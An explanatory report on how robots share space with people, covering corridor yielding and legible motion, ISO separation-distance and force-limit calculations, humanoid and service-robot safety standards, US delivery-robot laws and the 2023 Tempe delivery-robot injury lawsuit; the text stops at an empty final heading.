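# Robots that share space with people: yielding, predictability, trust and the limits of simulation

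## What yielding, predictability and trust mean when people and robots meet

Social robot navigation is the branch of robotics that deals with robots moving through places where people are also moving, such as corridors, pavements, cafeterias and factory floors. Much of it concerns brief encounters in which a robot and a person are heading for the same spot at the same time. The simplest is a head-on meeting in a corridor.

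Suppose a person and a robot meet in a corridor wide enough for two, and each steps towards one wall or the other at random. If they choose the same wall, they block each other and have to try again. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2, so they need two attempts on average, and one pair in eight is still stuck after three. *Unclogging Our Arteries* (Hart, Mirsky and colleagues, 2019) calls this by its popular name, the "hallway dance". It is rare between people. At the University of Texas at Austin, where service robots roam the computer science department, Hart and colleagues found that the most common problem was a person and a robot both stopping when they should have passed each other.

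*Conflict Avoidance in Social Navigation* (Mirsky, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) defines a conflict as a situation in which a person and a robot will collide unless at least one of them changes speed or path. A conflict precedes every collision, but many are resolved without one. Two shoppers whose trolleys are about to meet at the end of an aisle are in conflict, though they will probably never touch. According to the same paper, people can also perceive a conflict where there is none, for instance when a robot that would have passed clear seems to be coming too close. Yielding means changing speed or path, or stopping, so that the other party can go first, as people do when they stand back from a lift to let others out.

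### Three ways past each other

A fixed rule settles in advance which side to take (everyone keeps right) or who goes first (the robot always gives way). A person and a robot who each choose a side at random block each other in half of their meetings, but this falls to one in ten if the robot always keeps right and the person does so nine times in ten. This gain depends entirely on both following the same rule. Hart and colleagues deliberately had their robot move late and to its left, in a country where pedestrians usually keep right, and in preliminary runs the robot and the pedestrian got in each other's way every time.

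A rule that the robot gives way has some popular support. *Perceived Appropriateness*, a doctoral thesis at Delft (Zhou, 2025), found that people in narrow spaces strongly preferred a robot that moved aside and stopped, regardless of what it had done wrong beforehand. But the person has to know the rule, because if they also stop out of politeness, both end up waiting.

A robot can also signal which way it is about to move. In their main experiment, Hart and colleagues had people walk down a corridor 1.85 metres wide towards a robot that signalled a lane change at a distance of 4 metres and made it at 2.75 metres. The move came so late that people had to read the signal rather than react to the turn. With a flashing turn light, all 11 participants came within a metre of the robot, close enough to make it stop. With an animated head on a screen, which turned to face the way the robot was about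 to go, 8 of 16 came that close. The groups are small, and the better signal only brought the rate for a robot on the "wrong" side back to chance. The group's earlier work had shown that people understood the light once they had seen the robot use it for an ordinary turn, so part of the problem was that the signal was unfamiliar. Misleading signals also make conflicts more likely. When the researchers' helpers walked through a busy student building looking away from the side they meant to take, 49 per cent of their head-on meetings with other people ended in a bump, a brush or a last-moment dodge, against 30 per cent when they looked where they were going.

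The remaining option is for the robot to predict which side the person will take and go to the other. But the person is also guessing what the robot will do, so each prediction depends on the other, and two attentive parties can still dodge the same way. Committing early to a side helps because it gives the person something definite to predict. *Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers* (2022) presents a controller that settles quickly on a side even when nothing favours left or right. The paper proves that the controller breaks the deadlock without any model of how people behave, and confirms this in trials with people.

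### Predictable and legible motion

Early commitment works because people infer a robot's intentions from how it moves. Researchers distinguish predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal expects, as when a bus pulls in at its stop. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly infer it, as when a cyclist drifts to the middle of the road well before turning.

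A motion can be predictable without being legible. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the example of an arm reaching for one of two adjacent targets. A straight reach is efficient and predictable, but an onlooker cannot tell until late which target it is heading for. A reach that curves outwards early is less efficient but reveals the target sooner. Predictability concerns the probability of the motion given the goal, while legibility concerns the probability of the goal given the motion so far.

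In a corridor, however, the robot's destination is obvious and of little use to the person coming the other way, who needs to know which side it will pass on. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, tested this with 45 people who walked back and forth along a two-metre-wide laboratory corridor against an oncoming robot. The robot ran five controllers in turn, of which one signalled its destination, three signalled its passing side, and one signalled neither. They measured how long before the closest approach the person and robot were already on course to pass at a comfortable distance. This was 0.08 seconds for the controller that signalled its destination, statistically no different from the 0.28 seconds for the one that signalled neither. For the three that signalled a side, it was between 1.16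 and 1.63 seconds. Participants rated the two controllers that adjusted their side to the person's movements as the most competent.

The experiment also bears on fixed rules, because in this corridor at least, showing a side early mattered more than choosing the customary one. There was clearly a convention, since 69 per cent of all encounters settled on the same side. The two controllers that left the choice to the person ended up on that side most often, in 81 and 76 per cent of encounters, but their encounters were also the latest to settle. A controller that picked a side at random and kept to it did better than either.

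### Why safety belongs to the pair

When a person meets a robot in a corridor, the outcome depends partly on how the person reacts. Probst, Wenzel and Dasi (2025) show this in *Responsibility and Engagement* with a very simple simulation. A robot that responds to nothing drives straight at a simulated pedestrian, a software agent that stands in for a person. They collide if the pedestrian doesn't respond either, and pass if the pedestrian steps aside. The robot's path is identical in both runs, so nobody could tell from that path alone whether the robot was safe.

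Probst and colleagues therefore calculate how much of the avoiding each party did. At each moment they compare what a party did with what would have happened if it had carried on as before, and credit it with the difference. They sent three kinds of robot through a simulated crowd of 20 pedestrians in a ten-metre square. In the typical (median) encounter, pedestrians did about 99 per cent of the avoiding when the robot ignored everyone. A robot that reacted only to obstacles within a metre did about 3 per cent of the avoiding, and one that followed the same movement rules as the pedestrians did about 33 per cent.

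Real people do a similar share of the avoiding. In the corridor experiment by Goyal and colleagues, the robot did only 9 to 23 per cent of it, depending on the controller. This is probably partly because the robot moved at 0.33 metres per second and the participants moved more than three times as fast. Doing a small share of the avoiding is not always a fault. As Probst and colleagues point out, nobody can expect a walker to make room for a robot coming up from behind.

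A robot can avoid touching anyone and still be unsafe, for example by making a pedestrian jump off the kerb into traffic. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino et al., 2023) therefore includes in its account of safety that a robot should not induce people to injure themselves. Avoiding this takes collaborative competence, the ability to anticipate what a person will do, adapt to it, and divide work or space with them. Two cooks who share a small kitchen without bumping into each other have this ability. A robot without it may depend on the people around it being alert, so the problem may not show for months, until the robot meets someone who is looking at a phone.

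### Physical safety, reliability and perceived safety

Three outcomes are easy to confuse. Physical safety means no harmful contact. Reliability here means that the robot completes its task without standoffs. Perceived safety means that the person feels at ease. Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, stress that a robot can meet strict safety standards and still seem threatening to people.

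Improving one of these can make another worse. A robot that halts whenever a person comes within three metres will hit almost nobody, but it will never get through a busy corridor. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off in machines that work alongside people, where a robot that relies on avoidance alone may stop or withdraw so often that working with it becomes impossible. A smaller margin lets the robot through, but people may start to flinch. In one simulated run by Probst and colleagues, a robot overtook a slow walker from behind and earned full credit for avoiding a collision. When the researchers counted anything under a metre of free space as a conflict, the credit fell to 64 per cent. The robot still had not touched the walker, but a real person might well have been startled.

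People can also feel safer around a robot without being any safer. Soft, rounded robots look gentle, and Pagliarani and colleagues cite a caregiving study in which one brief session with a soft gripper raised people's trust in robots, but softness alone doesn't limit how hard a robot pushes. An encounter can also improve without people noticing. Goyal and colleagues repeated their corridor experiment with 45 other people, who listened to a recording and answered questions on a phone as they walked. The two side-signalling controllers still settled encounters earlier than the one that signalled nothing (2.35 and 1.78 seconds before the closest approach, against 0.81). The participants' ratings no longer differed between the controllers, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown this improvement.

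Trust is a further complication because it changes what people do. A person's trust in a robot is calibrated when they rely on it as much as its reliability in that situation warrants. For example, a driver who follows the satnav on the motorway but doubts it on a farm track has calibrated trust in it. In the corridor, people who trust the robot too much step in front of it because they assume it will stop, while those who trust it too little flatten themselves against the wall even though it would have gone round them.

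Pagliarani and colleagues distinguish trust, a state of the person, from trustworthiness, a property of the robot in a given setting. They describe two common ways in which trust fails to match trustworthiness. Someone may trust a robot equally whether it succeeds 60 or 90 per cent of the time, or may assume that a robot that grasps objects well will also hand them over safely. They consider overestimating a robot worse than underestimating it, because overestimating can lead to unexpected contact, while underestimating only leaves useful abilities unused. That seems right for a robot arm, but it is less clear on a narrow pavement, where someone who underestimates a robot can also be hurt by swerving too widely to avoid it.

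### The eight principles of social navigation

Francis and colleagues, a large group from universities and companies, call a robot's navigation "social" if the robot reaches its own goals while adjusting its behaviour so that the experience of those around it gets no worse, and perhaps gets better. They break this definition down into eight principles.

| Principle | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
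| Safety | Protect people, other robots and the surroundings | Not running over someone's toes |
| Comfort | Cause no annoyance or stress | Keeping a distance and moving without jitter |
| Legibility | Behave so that others can work out the robot's goal | Showing early on which side it will pass |
| Politeness | Be respectful and considerate | Saying "excuse me" when it has to pass close by |
| Social competency | Follow social, political and legal norms | Keeping to the side that local people keep to |
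| Understanding other agents | Predict and accommodate what others are doing | Noticing that two people are in conversation before passing between them |
| Proactivity | Take the initiative to prevent or end a deadlock | Inviting the person to enter the lift first |
| Response to context | Behave in a way that suits the place, the task and the people | Putting speed before politeness when carrying an emergency drug to a doctor |

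Francis and colleagues treat the first seven items on the list as objectives and context as what determines their weights. The weights matter because the objectives compete. A robot that always waits is polite, but when several cautious drivers meet at a four-way junction, nobody moves until one of them takes the initiative. Studies of self-driving cars suggest that some assertiveness can be desirable where other drivers expect it. The list sets no limit on assertiveness, and a delivery company and a pedestrian may well disagree about where it should be.

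The principles also differ in how researchers can check them. Researchers can count collisions in a simulator, but comfort is a human reaction, so they need people to measure it. The cases that follow draw on four kinds of evidence. In a field observation, researchers watch a robot among passers-by who follow no script. In a laboratory experiment, such as the corridor study by Goyal and colleagues, they recruit people and stage the encounter. In a human-in-the-loop test, a real person controls the human figure inside a simulation. In a fully simulated test, like those of Probst and colleagues, software agents replace people. Each method is generally easier to control and repeat than the one before it, but less like an encounter on a real pavement.

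## Stopping in time: factory arms and humanoid robots

Engineers who install robot arms in factories have mostly assumed that a worker may turn and walk straight at the arm at any moment, and made sure the arm has stopped by the time the worker reaches it. Because the robot does all the yielding, neither has to guess which way the other will go, as a robot and a person in a corridor must.

The old way to stop a factory arm before someone reaches it is a fence with a gate that cuts the power when opened. A newer way replaces the fence with a sensor, such as a laser scanner, that measures the distance to the nearest person. If the person comes closer than the protective separation distance, the arm slows down or stops, and it can resume once they have moved away. That distance is the smallest at which the arm can still stop before a person walking towards it reaches it. Engineers call this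 method speed and separation monitoring.

### Calculating the protective separation distance

The usual formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) with the title *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016). It adds up six lengths:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose a person walks towards an arm at 1.6 metres per second, a brisk pace and the usual assumption in machine safety. The arm is moving towards them at 1.0 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 seconds.

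| Term | What it covers | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | The person's travel until the robot is at rest | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
| S_r | The robot's travel while the system is still reacting | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| S_s | The robot's travel while braking | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.15 m |
| C | How far a hand or arm can reach in before the sensor registers it | 0.20 m for C, Z_d and Z_r together |
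| Z_d | Error in the measured position of the person | (included above) |
| Z_r | Error in the measured position of the robot | (included above) |

The total is 1.09 metres. More than half of that is the distance the person travels, because they keep walking during both the reaction and the braking. The braking term includes a factor of ½ because an arm that slows evenly from 1.0 metre per second to a stop averages half that speed.

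Halving the arm's speed also halves its stopping time if the braking force stays the same. The person then walks 0.40 metres in the 0.25 seconds before the arm stops, while the arm covers 0.05 metres while reacting and about 0.04 while braking. The total falls by 0.40 metres to 0.69. The arm's shorter path accounts for only 0.16 metres of that reduction, and the rest comes from giving the person less time to approach.

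With these brakes, the distance for any arm speed v is 0.36 + 0.58v + 0.15v² (in metres, with v in metres per second). A controller can also use this formula in reverse to work out how fast the arm may move, given where the nearest person is. The permitted speed is about 0.77 metres per second when that person is 0.9 metres away, and it falls to zero at 0.36 metres. The arm can therefore slow down as someone approaches and speed up again as they leave, instead of halting abruptly at a line on the floor.

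### What the distance guarantees and what it costs

If every figure in the sum is right, the arm will have stopped by the time the person reaches it, even if they weren't paying attention. Unlike in the corridor experiments, the outcome doesn't depend on how the person reacts.

A gap of 1.09 metres is too small if the person runs instead of walking. At 2.5 metres per second, a runner covers a metre in the 0.4 seconds that the arm in the example needs to react and stop. The arm covers another 0.25 metres, so they meet while it is still moving. The stopping time matters as much as the person's speed, since an arm with a heavy load may take longer to stop. The current standard for the robots themselves, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), therefore has a binding annex on how to measure stopping time and distance.

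The sensor also has to detect the person. Fismen (2025) points out in *A beginner's guide to safe human-robot collaboration* that the flat laser scanners on mobile robots usually sit about 20 centimetres above the floor and scan only at that height, so they miss low objects in front of the robot and anything that hangs from the ceiling or sticks out from a shelf. Fismen co-founded a company that sells a competing sensor, but the limitation follows from scanning at a single height. A scanner at shin height can't detect whether a worker is leaning forward with an arm outstretched, which is why the formula includes the allowance C.

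The guarantee also does not cover every hazard near a robot. A person can still walk into a stopped arm or cut themselves on what it is holding.

An arm that stops whenever someone comes too close loses working time. If a worker fetches a part from a bin beside the arm once a minute and spends six seconds inside the protective distance each time, the arm stands still for a tenth of its working time, and it loses more time slowing down and starting again. A faster arm may not make up the loss, because it needs more clearance. At 2.0 metres per second the arm in the example needs 2.12 metres, nearly twice as much as at 1.0. If the arm is treated as a point, the area that people have to stay out of grows from 3.7 to 14.1 square metres, and in a cramped workshop somebody will be inside it much more often.

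A factory can address this by moving the bin, marking a walkway on the floor, or scheduling deliveries for when the arm is idle. A robot in a crowd can't rely on such changes, and under the same rule it may hardly move at all.

### Allowing contact but limiting its force

The main alternative is power and force limiting, which allows the robot to touch people as long as it does not press or hit too hard. The robot is usually light and rounded, and it stops when its joints meet unexpected resistance. A worker can then stand beside it and reach across its path.

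ISO/TS 15066 sets limits for different parts of the body, based on the level at which contact begins to hurt. If a robot traps someone against a surface, it may press on the face with no more than 65 newtons, on the chest or hand with no more than 140, and on the thigh with no more than 220. A 14-kilogram suitcase weighs about 140 newtons. In a brief knock, where the body is free to move away, the limits for the chest, hand and thigh are twice as high. The doubling does not apply to the face or skull. The specification also limits pressure separately, because a force that is harmless through a padded surface can break the skin through the tip of a screwdriver.

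Limits on contact force restrict a robot's speed. In a simple model of a knock, the body acts as a spring that stops the robot, and the peak force is F = v√(μk). Here v is the speed at contact, k is the stiffness of the body part, and μ is an effective mass that combines the robot's moving mass with the mass of the body part. Doubling the speed doubles the force, while doubling the effective mass raises it by about 40 per cent. With an effective mass of 10 kilograms and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, a knock at 0.5 metres per second produces a peak force of 250 newtons, just under the 280-newton limit for the chest. At 1.0 metre per second, the peak force is 500 newtons.

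So the arm that could work at 1.0 metre per second with people at a distance would have to slow to about 0.56 if it might bump into someone's chest, but it would not have to stop whenever people came near. The two methods also work well together, because an arm can run fast while the area is empty and slow to a speed at which contact is tolerable when someone walks in, which avoids many of the stops.

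Force limiting also has a weakness, because it doesn't make a dangerous object safe in the arm's grip. For example, no reasonable limit on force makes it safe to share a table with an arm that is waving a knife.

### How ISO 10218 took up the specification

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot as it leaves the manufacturer. Part 2, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), covers the finished installation, including the tool, the workpiece and the program. ISO published new editions of both parts in February 2025. ISO/TS 15066 began as a supplement to ISO 10218.

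Sources differ on what then happened to the specification, ISO/TS 15066. Intertek, a testing and certification company, mentions only "improved alignment" with it in *ISO 10218 Update*. IBF Solutions, which advises on machine safety, reports that the new standard has incorporated its content. On its web page for buyers of Part 2, ISO says that the standard "complements" the specification, which suggests that the two still cover different parts of the subject.

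The standards themselves resolve most of this. The forewords of both parts list the incorporation of material from ISO/TS 15066 among the main changes. Both introductions explain that most of its requirements went into Part 2 because collaboration depends on the application rather than on the robot alone. Part 1 took the requirements for robots that manufacturers intend for such uses. Part 2 now has a binding annex on the separation distance, along with annexes on contact limits and how to check them that ISO labels "informative", meaning they give guidance. The sales page is unreliable in any case, since it also lists new material on climate change and "anti-bribery functions", which presumably came from the description of another standard.

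However, ISO's catalogue still listed the old specification, ISO/TS 15066, as published and current in June 2026, following a review in 2022. ISO has had it marked for revision since June 2025. Anyone planning a new installation should start from the 2025 standard, but the continued existence of both documents probably explains some of the confusion.

The new editions also drop the term "collaborative robot", since ISO holds that only an application can be collaborative. The same arm may be harmless when it hands over a box of tissues and dangerous when it hands over a hot bolt. Probst and colleagues made a similar point about corridors, where nobody could judge a robot's safety from its path alone. But the assessment in ISO 10218 covers only the tool, the task and the layout. The standard deals with the person by restricting who may be there. It applies to workplaces that exclude the public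 or restrict its access, and where the people near the robot are working adults.

Part 1 divides industrial robots into two classes and includes a test of the maximum force that a Class I robot can exert. According to IBF Solutions, Class I is for very weak machines that pose no significant hazard, so their control systems have to meet less demanding requirements. The great majority of industrial robots fall into Class II.

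### Why a humanoid cannot simply stop

Everything so far relies on the robot being safe once it has stopped. A factory arm is bolted down, and if the power fails, its brakes clamp the joints and it stays where it is. A robot on two legs has to keep making small corrections to stay upright, so if it loses power, it may fall on the person it was stopping for. Locking its joints doesn't help, because a rigid robot balanced on one foot will still fall over.

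A falling robot can also hit someone standing beyond the 1.09 metres that were enough for the arm in the earlier example. If a robot 1.7 metres tall topples without bending, its head lands 1.7 metres from its feet. The far end of a stiff, uniform rod of that length, falling from upright, hits the floor at about 7 metres per second. A real robot would bend and crumple, so this is a rough upper estimate, but it is many times the speeds at which force limiting keeps a knock tolerable.

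A walking robot is harder to stop than a factory arm, even with the power on. If it is halfway through a step, it has to put its foot down before it can stand still, and it may need another step to steady itself. Its stopping time and distance therefore depend on when in its stride a person appears. Designers could make it kneel or sit down before the power goes off, or step back while staying upright. But all of these need working motors, sensors and balancing software, and an emergency stop is meant to work when those have failed.

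In *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, from the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP robotics lab, researcher Alexander Robey says that shutting a robot down at preset limits was often enough in the past because designers could foresee most of the risks. He thinks robots that respond to many kinds of input in real time need several layers of protection.

Few humanoids are at work so far. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 7,000 sales of full-size humanoids (taller than 1.4 metres) in 2025, out of almost 250,000 professional service robots, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). The federation lists safety standards, cost and the lack of a strong business case among the obstacles to wider use. It says most current uses are specialised and often need a person to operate the robot remotely.

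ISO's proposal for a new standard described a gap in the existing ones. ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot moving around. ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, excludes machines that have to balance, and ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, doesn't apply in factories. Yet companies were already using balancing robots in their facilities.

The new standard will be ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. It was a working draft in June 2025. A year later ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, with several rounds of comment and voting still to go before publication.

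When it is finished, it will cover only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. A second part, on installing the robots, is to follow. It will also exclude robots whose speed and direction of travel an operator controls entirely. Many humanoids still depend on remote operators, so some of those now in use may fall outside it.

### China's first national standards for humanoids

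China has moved faster, and its first six national standards for humanoid robots take effect on 1 April 2027, according to *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), a Beijing Daily interview with E Lei, who is in charge of standards at the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center. The centre led the drafting of the standard on motion control. The others cover general terms and structure, perception, decision-making and planning, manipulation, and platforms for testing robots in simulation.

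According to the newspaper, a humanoid that comes near a person should move at no more than 0.5 metres per second, about half the pace of an adult out for a stroll. The article calls this both a "recommended" maximum and a safety "red line", which leaves it unclear whether the limit is mandatory. Standards normally use "shall" for requirements and "should" for advice, and the article keeps to this distinction for other figures. For example, a humanoid "shall" recalculate its whole-body movement at least every 20 milliseconds, while the control of each joint "should" repeat at least every millisecond. The article doesn't quote the clause on walking speed, so the figure is best treated as a recommended limit until the wording of the standard shows otherwise.

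A speed limit of this kind is useful, but it protects people much less than a protective separation distance does. In the earlier example, an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second contributed only 0.09 of the 0.69 metres. Most of the rest came from the person's walking, which a limit on the robot cannot change. The report also gives no distance at which "near" begins and no time within which the robot must stop, so nobody can work out whether it will stop before someone reaches it. The limit also cannot control how fast a robot falls if it loses its balance.

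Most of the other figures in the article are minimum requirements for performance. A humanoid has to walk steadily at 1 metre per second or more on level ground without a load. With one arm, it has to succeed in at least 90 per cent of attempts to grasp a rigid object and 85 per cent for objects that deform or break easily. It also has to update its information about its joints and posture at least 200 times a second. E says it can barely move below that rate. Beijing Daily quotes him as calling the figures a floor, not a ceiling. They affect safety indirectly, because a robot that reacts late or drops things is more likely to hurt someone nearby, but meeting them does not ensure that it will avoid walking into people.

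The sixth standard, on simulation platforms, is meant to let every manufacturer test its robots in the same virtual scenes under the same rules. Until now, companies have counted things like parcels sorted per hour in different ways, so buyers could not compare their claims. A common platform can fix that, but it can produce comparable scores even if no simulated person ever changes their mind halfway across a room. Whether a good score also predicts what happens around people depends on how the platform represents them, if it does so at all.

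In August 2026 China's industry ministry published a draft guideline that calls for at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The draft also covers safety governance, ethical requirements and assessments of social impact. At the same time, the ministry was pushing for capacity to deploy humanoids on the scale of 10,000 units.

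### Robots at home and the dispute over ISO 13482

The main international standard for robots outside factories is ISO 13482. The current edition, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people, and robots that carry them. It predates ISO/TS 15066, and ISO warned at the time that no complete, internationally recognised data existed on how hard an impact must be to cause pain or injury.

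The replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, will also cover commercial service robots and account for physical contact between robots and people. ISO put a draft to a vote in 2024 and registered the final text for approval in July 2025. In June 2026 ISO still listed it as a final draft. Intertek has since advertised a webinar on the "updated EN ISO 13482:2026 standard", which is weak evidence that publication is close or has already happened in Europe.

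Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute in South Korea, thinks the revision avoids the hardest problem. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), he argues that a robot changes what a person does, which changes what the robot perceives and does next, so safety is "not a fixed property of the machine alone". He grants that ISO 13482 and its guidance recognise hazards other than contact, such as unpredictable behaviour and wrong decisions by the robot, but objects that they set no binding criteria, test methods or means of enforcement for these hazards.

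Lee argues that limiting where and how a household robot may be used, as factories do with their robots, would defeat its purpose. A factory can restrict the task, the space and the people in it, but a household robot has to cope with children, visitors, pets, clutter and frail residents, so being safe only around healthy adults in tidy rooms is not enough.

ISO does not appear to have answered him publicly. On enforcement, it could fairly reply that it writes standards and leaves others to enforce them. As Fismen explains, compliance is often voluntary, and standards are effective largely because business customers insist on them. This is less reassuring in a home, where the customer is a family that has probably never heard of ISO 13482.

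The lack of tests is harder to excuse, although such tests would be difficult to run. A laboratory can measure the force of a robot's arm with a gauge, but to find out whether a robot's hesitation at a kitchen door makes an 80-year-old step backwards over a rug, it would need 80-year-olds or a convincing substitute, and the results would vary from person to person. Existing tests for household robots measure something simpler. iTeh Standards' *January 2026* (2026) describes a new European edition of IEC 62849, which includes stronger tests of how well household robots avoid obstacles but sets no safety requirements or minimum scores. Research has a similar bias. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, and that standards and social questions received less attention.

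Lee also asks who decides what counts as normal behaviour, and whose way of walking sets the baseline. He points out that older adults, often the main intended users of care robots, are not systematically represented in the groups that write the standard. The formula for factory arms already uses one such baseline. It assumes a person who walks at 1.6 metres per second, which is reasonable for a working adult on a factory floor. In a living room, a child may run at the robot much faster than that. An elderly person will probably approach more slowly, which gives the robot more time to stop, but they may be reaching out to it for support, and a robot that backs away to keep its distance could make them fall.

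## Delivery robots on city pavements: the rule that robots give way

Unlike a factory, which can control who comes near its robots, a pavement is open to everyone, so a delivery robot may meet a toddler, a jogger and someone with a white cane on a single trip. The robots are mostly wheeled boxes, some only about 60 centimetres tall, that carry takeaway meals over short distances. In the United States, states and cities regulate them largely through traffic law. Most state laws class them as pedestrians but require them to give way to human pedestrians, according to Pittsburgh City Paper's *Pennsylvania legalizes autonomous delivery robots, classifies them as pedestrians*.

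### What the statutes require

Under the Arizona Legislature's *28-1224. Operation requirements*, a robot must give way to "all other traffic", or at least not block its right of way, and that traffic includes pedestrians. It must also not "unreasonably interfere" with them, and its operator must have it "monitored or controlled" to ensure this.

Pennsylvania's legal definition of "pedestrian", given in *Bulletin No. 21-02* (2021) from the state's transport department, PennDOT, lists delivery robots alongside people who use wheelchairs. The robots must still yield to all pedestrians and cyclists in pedestrian areas, according to PennDOT's *Apply to Operate a Personal Delivery Device*. They must also use the shoulder of a road rather than the pavement where it is safe and practicable, which avoids some conflicts.

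The table adds the speed limits from the Arizona Legislature's *28-1225. Areas of operation; speed limits* and the braking rules from Arizona Revised Statutes' *28-1226. Equipment* (2023) and Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes' *Section 8518* (2020).

| | Arizona | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed among pedestrians | 12 mph; a city may lower this, but not below 7 mph | 12 mph |
| Top speed on or beside a road | 20 mph | 25 mph |
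| Weight without cargo | No limit in the sections on operation and speed | 550 pounds (250 kg) |
| Brakes | Must allow "a controlled stop" | Must bring the robot to a complete stop from 25 mph or less |
| Human oversight | "Monitored or controlled" | An operator within 30 feet for the first 180 days, then remote monitoring |

These limits allow much faster machines than the ones now on the streets. Twelve miles an hour is 5.4 metres per second, about four times walking pace, while the robots that the company Coco runs in Chicago can do only about 5 mph. The 550-pound weight limit is also high. Pittsburgh City Paper points out that Washington State allows 120 pounds, and a 550-pound robot hits with more than four times the energy of a 120-pound robot at the same speed.

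Neither braking rule sets a stopping distance, but the formula for factory arms gives a rough idea of one. If a delivery robot reacted and braked as well as the arm in the earlier example, its protective separation distance from someone walking towards it would be 2.4 metres at 5 mph, 3.6 metres at 7 mph and 7.8 metres at 12 mph. A loaded robot on a wet pavement would need more. An Arizona city that considers 12 mph unsafe on a crowded street can lower the limit to 7 mph, but no further.

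### What "yield" leaves open

These provisions don't say how early a robot has to yield. A robot that slows down ten metres away and one that brakes at the last moment both comply if the person gets past first, but the person may step into the road to avoid the one that brakes late.

They also don't specify how much space a robot must leave. When Arizona was considering its law, a speaker for the robots gave an assurance that one "will get within 18 inches and then it will stop" (KJZZ, 2018). A robot that stops 18 inches (46 centimetres) away has still yielded, though that distance is less than half the one-metre margin that Probst and colleagues used.

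It is also unclear whom a robot must yield to. In Pennsylvania a robot must yield to all pedestrians, and the definition of a pedestrian includes robots. Taken literally, this requires two robots that meet on a pavement to each let the other go first. A court is unlikely to read it that way, but the law contains no other rule for a programmer to follow. Arizona requires robots to yield to "all other traffic", which includes pedestrians, cyclists and cars without ranking them, so a robot caught between a car and a pedestrian must yield to both.

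Sometimes a robot has no room to yield. Pennsylvania allows robots up to 81 centimetres wide. On a pavement 1.5 metres wide, a robot of that size leaves 69 centimetres free, which is narrower than most doorways. If it stops to let a wheelchair user pass, it blocks their way. It would have to back up to a wider spot or leave the pavement, and backing up has its own dangers.

### The Tempe lawsuit

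On the morning of 22 September 2023, Trudy Perez, a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University in Tempe, was working beside the entrance to a garage. A food delivery robot from Starship Technologies' campus fleet came along the pavement. She told police that she waited for it to pass, and that when she then walked behind it, it reversed into her and knocked her down.

Security cameras filmed this from two angles. Van Buhler (2023), the officer who attended, wrote in *Starship Robot Vs Ped Incident* that the robot "abruptly" changed direction, hit Perez and kept reversing as she fell. It then moved forward a few feet and reversed towards her again while she lay on the ground. A police analyst who watched the footage added that it stopped before hitting her a second time. The police account therefore describes one blow, while the headline of Cortright (2026) is *Arizona Woman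 Sues Food Delivery Robot Company for Repeatedly Striking*. Van Buhler noted a cut about ten centimetres long on her arm and pain in her lower back, and recorded the event as "no crime".

Her lawsuit, which became public in July 2026, accuses Starship of negligence, putting a defective product on the pavement, and failing to yield to a pedestrian as state law requires, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026). It also accuses an unidentified remote operator of either failing to step in or steering the robot backwards into her. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports that the alleged injuries include a spinal fracture, and her lawyers say she has a "lifelong impairment". The police report mentions no fracture, though Perez had not yet seen a doctor when Van Buhler spoke to her.

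Starship had given its version two years earlier, in 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize* (2024). A spokesperson said that the robot touched a pedestrian "at extremely low speed after detecting an oncoming vehicle", and that the company had investigated thoroughly. This fits only part of what Van Buhler saw. A car did approach the garage shortly beforehand, and the robot backed away from it. But when the robot reversed again and hit Perez, Van Buhler saw no car trying to enter and nothing else in front of the robot. When asked about this, Starship declined to discuss the details and said that its insurer was handling the matter.

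The robot may have detected something outside the cameras' view, or mistaken something harmless for a car. Its recordings might show which. KYMA says that Starship gave video from the robot to police, but the police report says only that the company expected to have footage about 24 hours after the robots returned to their dock.

If Starship's account is right, the robot hit a pedestrian because it was giving way to a car. It would have yielded to the car but not to Perez, though "all other traffic" includes both. Perez had done what most people would consider safe and polite by letting the robot go first and passing behind it. Its forward motion gave her good reason to expect it to keep going, and a rule about who goes first offers little protection against a machine that suddenly turns back.

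Remote supervision might not have helped either. Starship had 19 robots out that morning, and Arizona's section on operation doesn't limit how many robots one person may watch or how long they may take to intervene. A robot that starts reversing a metre from someone, even at half walking pace, reaches them in about a second and a half. A supervisor would have to be watching that robot already to stop it in time, so protection from a sudden reversal has to come mainly from the robot's own sensors and software.

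### Blocking the way without touching anyone

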